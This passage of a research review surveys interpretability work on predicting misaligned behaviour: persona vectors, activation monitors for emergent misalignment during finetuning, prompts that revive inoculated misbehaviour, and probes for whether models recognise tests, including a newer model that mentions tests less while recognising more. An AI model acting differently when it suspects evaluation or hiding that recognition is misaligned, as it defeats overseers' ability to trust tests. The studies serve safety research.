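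Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. They then tried to find the features without those prompts, using only activations on the training data. The toxic persona feature and three related to sarcasm still ranked among the 100 features whose activations increased most. But Wang and colleagues don't know how well someone could identify the features that mattered without already knowing what misbehaviour to test for.

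### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic took a simpler approach. They prompted a model to display a trait, such as malice, and then to suppress it. To get a direction for the trait, they subtracted the model's average activation when suppressing it from its average activation when displaying it. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these directions predicted and controlled the personality changes caused by narrow training.

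The directions seem fairly durable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions extracted early in a model's pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, leaves open whether its findings about traits apply to other models or hold after further training.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more strictly in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. During training they regularly gave each model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. They used four sets of training data to learn how these movements relate to misaligned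 behaviour, then tested that relationship on three others.

The test covered 468 saved copies of the models from different stages of training. In 217 of them, more than 6% of replies were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of these 217 copies (about four) and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the rest (about five). Its AUC-ROC was 0.989.

The figures make the task look easier than it would be in practice. One of the three test sets never produced misalignment, and it supplied 156 of the 251 safe copies. Another contained bad medical and security advice, similar to the bad medical advice and insecure code the monitor was trained on. The timing of the alarms is more informative. In 20 of the 24 training runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm no later than the behavioural test crossed its threshold.

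Nghiem and colleagues compared their monitor with other measures of the activations, the size of the changes to the weights, and the training loss. The monitor was designed to predict the result of an ordinary behavioural test, so it couldn't measure misalignment more accurately than that test. It takes less work to run, because the model doesn't have to write replies and no grader has to read them. They propose using it to decide when to run the full test. They also found that harmless training can change the activations a lot, and that the monitor may need refitting if the training method changes.

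### Prompts that bring misbehaviour back

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which new prompts would revive misbehaviour that inoculation prompting had apparently suppressed. In this method, developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every harmful training example and remove it after training. The model tends to associate the harmful behaviour with the instruction and behaves well without it.

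The suppression is incomplete. The researchers' inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned replies 1.2% of the time without such an instruction and 48.1% of the time with it. Other prompts can also revive the behaviour, and it isn't always possible to tell which ones from their wording. Earlier researchers revived it even with the prompt "You write secure code".

For each new prompt, Kwon and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model began its reply and measured how similar it was to the average activation on the inoculated training examples. As an alternative predictor, they used a separate language model to measure how similar in meaning the prompt was to the original instruction. They ran a second experiment with a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and how strongly the prompts revived the behaviour.

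| Behaviour | Model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned replies | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned replies | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

This is good evidence that internals can predict behaviour on unfamiliar prompts better than the wording of those prompts can. But the text measure was a weak baseline for capital letters. Some prompts were instructions not to use capitals, and their wording was probably very similar to the original instruction despite having the opposite meaning. A language model that read both prompts and estimated the effect, as Opus did in the CHIVE study, would probably have done much better.

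The comparison also left out the model's outputs. A developer who can record the activation for a prompt can also let the model finish a few replies and grade them. The method would save effort mainly when the developer has thousands of prompts to screen, or when the behaviour is too rare to appear in a few replies. The developer also needs to know which layer to examine. Kwon and colleagues chose the one with the highest correlation, and finding it requires some behavioural results. They present the link as a correlation and haven't shown that the similarity causes the misbehaviour.

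### Recognising a test

The move from testing to real use is an unfamiliar situation that matters to every developer. If a model can tell the two apart, it may behave better during tests, much like a model with Srivastava's hidden switch. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between the two, based on how much information about the difference its internal representations contain. A model needs this information to behave differently in testing and real use, but it may have the information and not act on it.

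Several studies have found this information with probes. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied probes to 11 models released in 2024 and also asked each model directly whether the same 400 texts came from a test or from real use. The probe results are AUC-ROC values and the answer results are accuracies, which can't be compared as they are. The table therefore also gives the best accuracy each probe could reach if its scores for the two kinds of text followed bell curves of equal width.

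| Model | Probe, AUC-ROC | Probe, equivalent accuracy | Model's own answers, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 79% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 67% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 56% | 51% |

The probes were usually more accurate than the models' own answers. The exceptions were Gemma 2 2B, whose answers were more accurate than its probe, and Gemma 2 9B, where the two were about equal. Manek reports each probe at whichever layer scored best on these texts, which favours the probes. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions, so its low accuracy may partly reflect trouble following instructions.

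A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%, but the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Unprompted remarks alone would suggest that the newer model recognised fewer tests, but its answers to direct questions, which are also outputs, suggest that it recognised more.

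Asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested doesn't show whether it recognised the test at the time, because the question itself may prompt the idea. Probes avoid this problem, but to check a probe, researchers still need to know when the model has recognised a test. Knowing that a text came from a benchmark isn't enough, since the model may have treated it as an ordinary request.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create reliable labels for when a model recognises a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it did so, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then checked whether ten probes, activation oracles and another tool for translating activations into words could predict the sign before it appeared. None did so reliably, and the methods didn't consistently beat guessing.

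This is discouraging, because the model seems to rely on obvious clues. When its prompt stated that it belonged to a family of models that use the sign, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers to the MMLU exam questions and to 14.8% of its replies in ordinary conversations. Given equal numbers of each, guessing that every exam question gets the sign and no conversation does would be right about 92% of the time.

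The sign may be an imperfect label. The model added it to only 5.0% of answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but to 94.3% when the prompt also said that this was an evaluation. It may have learned to respond to exam-style wording and explicit statements more than to a general idea of being tested. The researchers also built the tools on the original model, so that the tools wouldn't just learn what the sign meant, and then applied them to the retrained one. Retraining may have changed the activations enough to make the tools less accurate.

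### From recognition to behaviour in real use

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes in six models distinguished prompts about tests from prompts about real use, with an AUC-ROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the strength of this signal didn't necessarily predict whether a model would mention being tested or how its outputs would change.

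Experiments that alter the signal offer better evidence. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type labels to its Python code during tests but not in real use. Pushing the model's activations in the direction associated with real use made it add fewer labels. The signal therefore helped cause the behaviour, although the researchers had trained the model to behave this way. In models without such training, the evidence is less consistent. Abdelnabi and Salem found that similar changes affected safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Knecht and colleagues found that inserting or removing remarks about being tested in open models' written reasoning had little effect on their answers.

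None of these experiments shows that a probe's reading during a test predicts how the same model will behave with real users. Showing this would require records of real use, and some now exist. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures whether models can tell tests from real use, and takes its examples of real use from the institute's own programming work with Claude. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had both simulated conversations and the rates of misbehaviour after release. They could add a probe to the simulations and check whether their forecasts are too low for the kinds of misbehaviour where the probe most strongly indicates a test.
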